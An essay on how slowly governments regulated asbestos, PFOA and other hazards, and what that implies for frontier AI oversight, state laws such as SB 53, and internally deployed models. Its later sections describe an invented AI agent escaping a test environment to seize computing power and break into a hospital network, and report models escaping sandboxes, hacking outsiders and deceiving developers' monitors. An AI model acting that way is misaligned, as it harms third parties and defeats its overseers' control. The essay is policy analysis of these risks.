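PTFE, which DuPont sold as Teflon, is a solid plastic that hardly reacts with anything. The known danger of PTFE itself comes from overheating. Rats died after breathing fumes from PTFE heated above 300°C, and in 1973 researchers found that fumes from a coated frying pan heated to 280°C could kill small birds. Workers who smoked cigarettes contaminated with the polymer developed a flu-like illness called polymer fume fever. These effects appear quickly, and doctors were discussing them in journals by the early 1960s.

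PFOA, also called C8, caused most of the harm associated with PTFE. Manufacturers used it to keep the ingredients evenly dispersed in water while the PTFE formed. It is one of the PFAS, a large family of persistent chemicals, and it could leave the factory in smoke, waste water and sludge. It contaminates drinking water, so even people who don't own a non-stick pan can take it in, and it stays in the blood for years.

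### What DuPont and 3M found

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents dating from 1961 to 2006 with the published science. DuPont made PTFE, and 3M supplied DuPont with PFOA.

| Year | What company staff found or wrote |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Teflon dispersing agents enlarged rats' livers at low doses. DuPont's chief of toxicology advised handling them "with extreme care". |
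| 1970 | A DuPont memo described C8 as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. |
| 1978 | DuPont's doctor found borderline raised liver function readings in 60% of 31 exposed employees. |
| 1979 | Two dogs died two days after a single dose of a PFOA salt. |
| 1981 | A survey covering eight pregnancies among exposed DuPont workers found two babies with birth defects, and a 3M study found eye changes in rat fetuses. |
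| 1990 | A DuPont laboratory linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats. |
| 1994 | A DuPont report mentioned a possible increase in prostate cancer at a 3M plant and advised looking for less toxic replacements. |

The companies gave their workers a more comforting account. A joint memo in 1980 compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt. In 1981 DuPont moved women away from the chemical but told employees it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects. When an unusually large share of workers near Teflon production had high liver enzyme levels, DuPont sent the samples to two laboratories and adopted the wider of their two normal ranges.

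3M did publish one important finding in 1980, that fluorochemicals were building up in its workers' blood, but its medical director said they had caused no ill effects. Outsiders had little other evidence. Gaber and colleagues found 595 papers on the toxicity of these chemicals from 1940 to 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980. They conclude that the companies relied more on silence than on manufacturing doubt. According to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, 3M researchers had also detected PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, in fish in the 1970s.

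These documents are limited as evidence because there are few of them and they came from lawsuits brought by Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was trying to prove DuPont's guilt. Some of the early findings were also weak. Eight pregnancies cannot establish that a chemical causes birth defects, and a much larger study later found no probable link. But DuPont took the result seriously enough to move its staff, so it had good reason to report the result and investigate further, and the documents clearly show that it did not do so.

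### The Parkersburg lawsuits and the C8 Science Panel

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1998, Wilbur Tennant, a local farmer whose cattle were dying, sued the company with his family. The suit established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, which seeped into the ground and local water. It also forced DuPont to hand over its internal studies. The parties settled in 2001.

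TSCA already required companies to tell the EPA about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. In 2004 the EPA used documents from the Tennant case to accuse DuPont of breaking that duty. DuPont settled in 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.2 million of environmental projects, the largest settlement of its kind at the time. By DuPont's own figures, products that depended on PFOA brought in about $1 billion a year, so the settlement equalled roughly six days' revenue from those products.

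A second lawsuit, *Leach*, covered people whose drinking water contained C8. DuPont agreed in the settlement to pay for a study of whether the chemical was making them ill. About 69,000 people took part, giving blood samples and medical histories, and a panel of three epidemiologists chosen jointly by the two sides analysed the results along with other research. The C8 Science Panel had to decide whether a link between C8 and each disease was more likely than not. In 2011 and 2012 it found a probable link with six conditions:

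- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- ulcerative colitis
- thyroid disease
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure caused by pregnancy

It found no such link for birth defects and many other conditions. DuPont paid for the research but did not control its conclusions, which avoided the usual problem with company-funded research. Both sides had also agreed to abide by the findings, so DuPont could no longer dispute that C8 could cause the six linked diseases, although each claimant still had to show that it had caused their own illness. By 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours had agreed to pay $670.7 million to more than 3,500 people, about 40 times the EPA settlement.

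### The phase-out and the limits on drinking water

3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. In 2006 the EPA asked eight large manufacturers, including DuPont, to stop using and emitting PFOA by the end of 2015, and they did so. The programme was voluntary, but the companies joined it after a penalty, two lawsuits and years of bad publicity. They agreed to do this five years before the C8 Science Panel reported its first links between PFOA and human disease.

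In 2019, the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on long-lasting pollutants, listed PFOA for elimination, with some exemptions. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

American drinking-water limits took longer, even though the chemicals were by then almost everywhere. In 2016 the EPA advised that water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS, but this advice was not legally binding. Scientists interpreted the same evidence differently. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes how New Jersey based its PFOS limit on damage to the immune system, while the EPA considered that evidence too uncertain. New Jersey pointed out that the EPA had used the same kind of effect to set limits for other chemicals.

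In 2022 the EPA cut its advisory level for PFOA to 0.004 parts per trillion, 17,500 times lower than the 2016 figure. In 2024 it set binding limits of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, roughly the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure, and gave water suppliers until 2029 to comply. The EPA said in May 2025 that it would keep both limits but intended to extend the deadline to 2031.

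### Where the time went

The length of the lag depends on which evidence it is measured from. Deane's 1898 report was a warning from a competent observer, but it did not prove how many workers were getting ill. DuPont's 1961 study showed that related chemicals harmed rats, but only the company could have acted on it. The figures below start from the earliest evidence that would have justified a serious investigation, except in the US asbestos row, which starts from Selikoff's study because Americans could already draw on decades of research from elsewhere.

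| Case | First evidence | First binding rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 (33 years) | 1999 (101 years) |
| Asbestos, United States | 1964 | 1971, OSHA's first workplace limit (7 years) | 2024, chrysotile only (60 years) |
| PFOA | 1961 | 2024, first US drinking-water limit (63 years) | 2019, global treaty listing (58 years) |

The lags are different when counted from the point when outsiders had good evidence. Britain made a rule just one year after Merewether and Price's report, but took 39 years after Wagner's paper to ban asbestos. For PFOA, counting from the Tennant settlement in 2001 shortens the lag to 18 years for the treaty and 23 for the American water limit.

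The next table divides the longest lag in each case into parts, according to what was mainly missing. The boundaries between the parts are a matter of judgement, since a government may lack both proof and the will to look for it.

| Period | Years | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos, Britain** | | |
| 1898–1930 | 32 | Proof. Inspectors noticed the harm, but nobody surveyed the workers. |
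| 1930–1931 | 1 | Nothing. The government wrote the rules. |
| 1931–1999 | 68 | Will. Officials barely enforced the rules and tightened them slowly. |
| **Asbestos, United States** | | |
| 1964–1976 | 12 | Legal authority. Congress had not yet passed TSCA. |
| 1976–1989 | 13 | Will, mostly in the White House, made worse by slow procedures. |
| 1989–2016 | 27 | Legal authority as the court interpreted it, and the will to try again. |
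| 2016–2024 | 8 | Speed. The EPA missed the new law's five-year timetable. |
| **PFOA** | | |
| 1961–2001 | 40 | Disclosure. The companies kept most of the evidence to themselves. |
| 2001–2011 | 10 | Proof of disease in people. |
| 2011–2024 | 13 | Will. The EPA relied on voluntary action and advice that nobody had to follow. |

In each of these cases, someone competent, either a factory inspector or a company toxicologist, saw the danger early. Lack of disclosure was the main obstacle for PFOA, but it mattered much less for asbestos, where governments failed to act on evidence that anyone could read.

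These periods do not show how much time a single reform would have saved. If DuPont had published its 1961 results at once, no American agency could have used TSCA against the chemical for another 15 years. The EPA might then have spent years on a ban and lost in court, as it did with asbestos. Even without government action, early disclosure would have let workers demand protection, outside scientists repeat the studies, and families near Parkersburg have their water tested decades sooner. But a legal duty to disclose was not enough to make DuPont do so, since it was breaking one for about 20 of the 40 years before the Tennant settlement.

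## What the chemical cases do and do not show about AI

Governments took decades to act on asbestos and PFOA. Several people have warned that governments could be as slow to act on AI, though not all of them have the same danger in mind.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, told a medical conference in 2019 that he thought of machine learning "kind of as asbestos". According to Berkman Klein Center's *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?* (2019), he made the comparison because the technology turns up everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and any hidden harm may become clear only when it is too hard to remove. In Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020), he added that companies build it into their products without any check on behalf of the public. He uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on answers that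 nobody can explain, as doctors long did with aspirin.

The fullest version is the 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, which starts from DuPont's concealment of what it knew about PFAS. It points out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want arms control, while people who compare it to electricity want investment. A comparison with chemicals suggests a need for agencies that measure hazards and set limits.

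Zittrain and the essay focus mostly on harm that builds up unnoticed, such as harm from faulty medical software or a hiring program that keeps ranking some candidates too low. Warren (2026), a US senator, applied the comparison to frontier models, saying that companies are not allowed to dump chemicals into water and hope nobody gets hurt. The comparison needs more testing before it can support claims about catastrophic risk.

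### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, American agencies were reading the same studies of chemicals and publishing wildly different estimates of the risk. Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a common method, and the National Academy of Sciences produced one in 1983, in a report nicknamed the Red Book. As the forever chemicals essay describes it, the Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps:

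1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause this harm at all?
2. Dose-response: how much harm does each dose cause?
3. Exposure assessment: how many people come into contact with it, and with how much?
4. Risk characterisation: what is the overall risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Deciding what to do about the answer is a separate job, called risk management. If the same people do both jobs, they may adjust the assessment to suit a policy they already prefer, or present a political choice as a scientific finding, as the White House did with its 10% discount rate for asbestos deaths.

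The second step shows how much an assumption can matter. Suppose that a dose of 1,000 units causes cancer in 10% of rats, and that people typically take in one unit. If risk falls in proportion to dose, one person in 10,000 will get cancer, or 30,000 people in a population of 300 million. If doses below ten units are harmless, nobody will. The rat study is consistent with both answers, so the result depends largely on which assumption the analyst chooses.

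AI developers currently do both jobs. A company selects the tests for its own model, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. If the jobs were separated, a body such as CAISI would report what a model could do and how confident the body was in that finding, while someone else would take public responsibility for accepting the risk. The four steps transfer less well to AI. Testers can often establish that a model can help with an attack, but there is no equivalent of a dose and no curve that converts a test score into expected deaths.

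The separation is not a complete solution even for chemicals. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, feared that endless refinement of risk estimates would become an excuse for delay. The separation is also easy to undo. According to the essay, a senior EPA official recently told the agency to stop using its specialist chemical programme's assessments and to have its policy offices do them instead.

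### Testing the comparison feature by feature

AI developers hold much of the evidence about their models, especially those they use only in-house, just as DuPont and 3M held much of the evidence about PFOA. But once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can test it. CAISI, for example, did not need DeepSeek's files to test V4 Pro. People near the Parkersburg plant could not easily have tested their water for PFOA, because they had no reason to look for it.

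The delay between exposure and harm is usually much shorter for AI. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after someone breathes asbestos, but a model that can break into computers can do so as soon as someone asks. Testers can observe this in a laboratory before anyone is harmed, so regulators don't have to wait decades for evidence, and companies can't so easily argue that the evidence reflects conditions they have since improved. This advantage applies only to abilities that tests reveal. If a model behaved well during testing but badly afterwards, regulators would again face a delay before the danger became apparent.

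Asbestos harm rises with exposure, so a late or partial rule still saves lives, as Britain's rules before the full ban probably did. A single irreversible event is different. If it has a chance *p* of happening each year, the chance that it happens before a rule arrives in year *T* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p* were 2%, a figure made up for illustration, a delay of 33 years, the time Britain needed for its first asbestos rules, would give a 49% chance that regulation came too late, compared with 8% for a delay of four years. Smaller AI disasters, such as a series of cyberattacks, would be more like the asbestos case, because a rule that came too late to prevent the first could still prevent the rest.

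Open models are as hard to withdraw as asbestos, which is still in old buildings, or PFOA, which is still in people's blood, but closed models are much easier to withdraw.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes them easier to regulate. Builders and mechanics used asbestos in thousands of small workplaces that inspectors never visited. Frontier AI development is closer to PFOA production, where the EPA could invite eight manufacturers to join its phase-out.

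The comparison with chemicals is weakest on substitutes. Oil refineries could insulate their pipes with mineral wool instead of asbestos because they needed only the heat resistance, not the sharp fibres that damage lungs. With frontier AI, the useful property is often also the dangerous one. A model that can find software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker to exploit. Developers can try to remove some narrow knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, and many customers could manage with an older model. But nobody has a product that matches a frontier model's capabilities without the risks that come with them.

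### Makers who warn and a product that keeps changing

Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress Doll's study of their workers, and DuPont reassured its staff about C8. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have told the public that their product may be extremely dangerous, and *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (Frampton, 2026) urges people to listen to them. So officials at least don't have to discover the general danger for themselves.

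Some people distrust these warnings. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects that the industry tells frightening stories to attract attention and investment. The industry is also divided. According to Maynard (2026) in *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said in September 2026 that AI safety was an engineering problem the companies were well placed to solve, and that alarm was itself doing harm.

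A regulator may learn very little from even a sincere warning. A company can say that some future model might threaten humanity without mentioning a fault in the one it sells today. Public warnings make officials more likely to notice the hazard, but they don't show officials where in the company to look.

The speed of change in AI makes the regulator's job harder. White asbestos was the same mineral in 1999 as in 1931, so Merewether and Price's survey remained useful for the rest of the century. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become about three times as efficient. At those rates, effective computing power grows 12- to 15-fold a year, more than doubling every four months. Danger need not grow at the same rate, but regulators may learn little about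 a new model from a careful study of the one it replaced.

### Why people remember the late cases

Asbestos and PFAS are famous partly because governments acted late. A hazard that officials catch early leaves few victims, so it leads to few lawsuits and documentaries. Suppose governments caught 80 of 100 hazards early and 20 late, and historians wrote about 18 of the late ones but only 4 of the early ones. Someone who read all the histories would find delay in 82% of them, about four times the true rate of 20%.

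Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined the opposite error, in which a government regulates a danger that turns out not to exist. The European Environment Agency had asked industry for examples for its first collection of late lessons in 2001 and received none it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later gathered 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled.

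They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count can't support so broad a claim. They counted a case as a false alarm only if they were at least 67% confident that the suspected risk was absent, so an extremely expensive rule against a tiny but real risk would not count. A critic writing for Cambridge Network also objected to this definition. The 88 cases came largely from a few books by people complaining about overregulation, not from a sample of all precautionary rules, so four in 88 is not an error rate. False alarms can also be deadly, since the swine flu measures caused some deaths.

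Early rules can also become unsuitable as technology changes. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the same limits applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament relaxed them in 1896.

### A faster response to chlorofluorocarbons

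Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray out of cans. DuPont, the company at the centre of the PFOA case, was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a theory that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

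American consumers began boycotting CFC sprays the following year. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) dates the US ban on most CFC sprays to 1976, while the chronology *Ozone and CFC's* gives 1978. Either way, the government acted within four years of the warning and before anyone had found the ozone hole. The head of the FDA described the choice as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk".

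DuPont asked for a delay of two or three years, but it also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the effort to extend the rules then stalled. Scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%, the Reagan administration had little interest in wider regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

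In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far worse than anyone had predicted. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

Morris credits the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious threat before the science is certain. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to financial incentives. Because of the American ban on CFC sprays, US producers had lost about 20% of the world market and DuPont was barely making a profit on CFCs. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont publicly endorsed international limits in 1986.

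Each explanation fits a different stage. Profit cannot explain the spray ban, which DuPont fought, but it helps explain the treaty, which would have been much harder to get without the largest producer's support. The ban also hurt American companies, which gave them a reason to want the same rule for their foreign competitors. This partly answers the claim that unilateral AI rules can only hand the lead to others, although it worked for CFCs because the companies had another product to sell.

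Falkner (2005) points out that the 1987 agreement was only a partial solution. Regular scientific and technical reviews led governments to tighten it repeatedly, and *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that it has halted 99% of production of these substances. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, however, Joe Farman, one of the scientists who found the ozone hole, attributed the apparent escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

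DuPont never said how much evidence would be enough for it to stop production, and it left itself to judge the evidence. In 1988, 13 years after its promise, it announced that it would stop. An AI developer's safety framework that names specific tests is better than DuPont's promise, but it has the same weakness if the developer runs the tests and decides whether the model has failed.

### Boilers, meat and thalidomide

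Steamboat boilers killed people suddenly and in public, so they may be a better guide than asbestos to how governments would respond to an AI accident. Congress needed three attempts to regulate them:

- In 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing, Congress required inspections. The law did not define a safe boiler. District judges chose the inspectors, and most people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building them.
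- In 1852, a month after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, Congress specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and licensed pilots and engineers. Local officials enforced the law unevenly.
- In 1871, six years after the overloaded *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,700 people, Congress created a national inspection service. Its inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications, and they could limit the number of passengers.

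The final version worked because it had exact standards, qualified inspectors and a central authority, and covered both how builders made the boats and how crews ran them. The first two laws had political attention, since Congress passed them within three months of the disasters that prompted them, but they lacked some of these features and fell short.

The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 got one important thing right at the first attempt by putting federal inspectors inside the packing plants, where they could stop contaminated meat before anyone ate it. The largest packers had opposed inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* frightened their customers. They then supported it as a way to win back trust, provided that taxpayers paid the inspectors. The law protected the public, and it also strengthened the largest packers because smaller competitors found compliance harder.

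Congress was more lenient with medicines that year. Manufacturers had to list certain ingredients truthfully, but the government could act against a dangerous drug only after it was on sale. In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

That requirement kept thalidomide off the American market. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The law allowed sales to begin unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the period each time. She then read a report of nerve damage in British patients and asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In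 November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA knew of only 17 in the United States. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused the application. She only had to find that the company had not shown the drug to be safe. With asbestos, by contrast, the EPA itself had to prove that the danger was unreasonable and that no milder rule would be enough.

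| Hazard | Who had the first good evidence | Who had to prove their case | Time to a binding restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | Factory inspectors | People who wanted a rule | 33 years |
| PFOA | The manufacturers | Regulators | 58 years (global treaty) |
| CFCs | University scientists, who published it | Regulators | 4 years at most (US sprays), 13 years (global treaty) |
| Thalidomide, United States | Doctors abroad | The manufacturer | In force before the drug arrived |

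Four cases are too few to isolate a single cause. Published evidence probably helped with CFCs, but the asbestos case shows that it isn't enough. It also mattered that people could easily give up CFC sprays. Thalidomide stayed off the market by default as long as Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, so the FDA did not have to start a new process.

An AI regulator could not copy the FDA's success exactly. Kelsey's delay was valuable because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and their injuries provided the missing evidence. If a catastrophe were worldwide, a regulator could not learn from another country's experience first. Several of the American injuries also came from trial samples that Richardson-Merrell gave to more than 1,000 doctors while it waited for approval. The AI equivalent is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within the company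 before releasing it.

### Which inferences survive

The chemical cases are not evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Asbestos was dangerous because of the shape and durability of its fibres, and a model's dangers have to be established by studying models. DuPont's files show that a company can conceal a hazard for decades despite a legal duty to report it. This is a good reason to check what AI developers report, but it is not evidence that any of them is hiding what it knows.

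The cases also give no reason to expect another lag of several decades. The CFC case shows that such delays are not inevitable, and California passed SB 53 less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and Britain's experience after 1931 shows how long a government can leave a weak rule in place.

The best-supported inference is that officials should settle in advance what evidence will trigger action, who will judge it and what happens while they are still unsure. The asbestos and PFOA cases went badly when sales continued during that uncertainty. Putting the burden of proof on frontier developers would make them wait instead, but it would mean giving up much more benefit than it did with hairspray or a sedative. The FDA's head could call the benefit of CFC sprays negligible, and nobody can say that about frontier AI. The argument for making developers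 wait therefore has to rest on the size and irreversibility of the possible harm, and on keeping the delay short for models that pass.

The analogy is misleading if people take it to mean that late control will be good enough. Britain's asbestos rules saved many lives even though they came decades after the first warning, and the Montreal Protocol could begin weakly and improve because the ozone layer was thinning gradually. A government that copied that schedule for AI would be assuming that the harm will also come gradually.

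## Can regulators see what happens inside the companies?

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so a regulator can learn a good deal without the company's help. A model that stays inside the company doesn't get this outside scrutiny, so officials know only what the company chooses, or is legally required, to tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, whose makers must give the FDA their trial plans before and during testing.

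Internal models can also be riskier to run. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Unlike customers' models, an internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change some of it, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Internal models also affect the models the public gets later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that its model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

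### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both deal with internal use directly, in nearly identical terms. They differ mainly in registration, deadlines and whistleblower protections.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
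| Registration | None | A statement to the state's financial regulator, renewed every two years |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, reviewed every year, and a transparency report before it releases a new model | The same |
| What it sends in confidence | A quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
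| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some employees, and an anonymous channel inside the company | No equivalent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with the other two state laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

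Each company writes its own safety framework, and California can penalise it for not following that framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

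The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes. If a fine changes a frontier developer's behaviour, it will probably do so through publicity, which is how OSHA's press releases made workplaces safer.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are also narrower than they sound, because they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out most of the staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this to late amendments to the bill. An eligible employee can raise a concern anonymously inside the company, which must then give monthly updates on its investigation.

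### A break-in by an unreleased model

An invented case shows how the rules would work. A large developer with offices in both states uses a new model only for its own research. On 1 March 2027 one of its AI agents, looking for more computing power, escapes a test environment and breaks into a hospital group's network. The next day a network engineer notices odd traffic and files a routine ticket. On 22 March an audit traces the traffic to the model.

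California's deadline is counted from the day the company discovers the incident, so in the example three weeks pass before the count starts. If the company never examined the traffic, the count would never start. The delay in the example is plausible, since OpenAI's engineers took about two months in 2026 to understand unauthorised traffic they had seen from the company's agents.

The company then has to decide whether the break-in is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 uses that term for four kinds of event:

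- harm that meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone;
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that kills or injures someone;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The duty to report therefore depends on details that the company usually learns first. The dates below assume that New York's deadline also runs from 22 March.

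| What the company finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The hospitals lost a day's records, but no patient suffered harm | Probably nothing |
| A patient was injured because doctors could not see her records | Tell New York by 25 March and California by 6 April |
| The agent is still in the network and could shut down life support | Tell an authority by 23 March |
| The agent hid its activity from the company's monitors, but nobody was hurt | Report it only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

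Suppose the company settles on the first row. The next document that might mention the break-in is its quarterly summary of internal risks. The law requires a summary of the company's assessments, not its logs or test results, so a few general sentences about the risks of internal agents might be enough. California's officials would not learn what the model can do and might not know it exists. The public would learn even less, because the law requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model to others.

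SB 53 would not require the company to tell the hospitals, which might know only that somebody had broken in. The engineer who saw the traffic could warn the state, but the act's whistleblower protection probably does not cover her, because her job is to run the network. She would also have to realise that her routine ticket mattered.

Even a prompt report might leave the cause unclear. Officials would want to know whether the agent got out because the test was badly configured or because the agent worked to get out, since better configuration would solve only the first problem. The company would give its own interpretation of the cause. For example, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back.

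### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face break-in tested these rules, and California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stronger bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

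OpenAI itself revealed the break-in. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got out of test environments, which suggests that one company's openness can put pressure on its rivals. But officials and the public learned of all three cases because the companies chose to disclose them, and a company with a worse incident and more to lose might not.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request to the break-in. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents while still training or testing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security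 and expose its confidential information.

That amendment would cover the hypothetical break-in if the agent could have seen patients' records. It might not cover an agent that sabotaged its developer's monitoring, or one that used another company's computers without exposing anything confidential. A wider rule could require companies to report every time a model gets past a security control without permission. Companies would then report many trivial events, and the state would need staff who could sort through them.

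Little else is public about how the law is working. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, is not due to publish an anonymised summary until January 2027. In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and others treat several basic questions as still open a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state is at least gaining some expertise.

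The law can't fairly be called a failure after one year, because its purpose is to build up evidence and confidential summaries may already be doing that. But the most important incident so far fell below the law's threshold, which lawmakers based on the size of the harm. To gather evidence about a dangerous ability, a regulator most needs to hear about near misses.

### Why internal models escape the rules

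Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before the break-in became public, and found three gaps in the American and European rules.

The first is uncertainty about what the rules cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A model can also move gradually from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. Lawmakers could set a threshold, such as a share of the company's computing power, but a low one would burden ordinary research and a high one would allow a lot of unsupervised use.

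Timing causes another gap. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change looked important. Both state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. By the time the quarterly summary is due, the company may have made several versions of the model for different jobs.

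The hardest gap to close is that officials don't know what exists. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information from it. With internal AI, the facts needed to establish this, such as how much computing power went into a model, are inside the company. New York's register partly solves this by making developers identify themselves, but it doesn't list their internal models. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. This is a much stronger power than either state has, but officials would still have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban deploying models that break its rules, but the ban would apply to a model only once the developer made it available outside the company.

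The European Union's AI Act probably covers more, since it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". It also covers serious incidents involving a model, even if the company never releases it. But the detailed reports on a model's abilities are due when the company places it on the market. For an internal model, European officials would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

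These gaps matter most when a company keeps its best models unreleased for months. If a company has few internal models and long pauses between releases, its public products are a fair guide to the models it has, so the gaps matter less.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Evidence from a company is useful only if it is reliable. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models, and the evaluation group METR has checked several of these reports against private versions. The reviews show what an outsider with access can learn that a reader of the public report can't.

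Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. In the section on misalignment, the problem of models acting against their makers' intentions, Anthropic argues that its models probably do not have strong hidden abilities. It also argues that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that it is very unlikely that a model has a severe, general fault that nobody has noticed. If a model misbehaved anyway, Anthropic says its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

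In the report, Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for contractors, who exchanged 133 million messages with its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the company now rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

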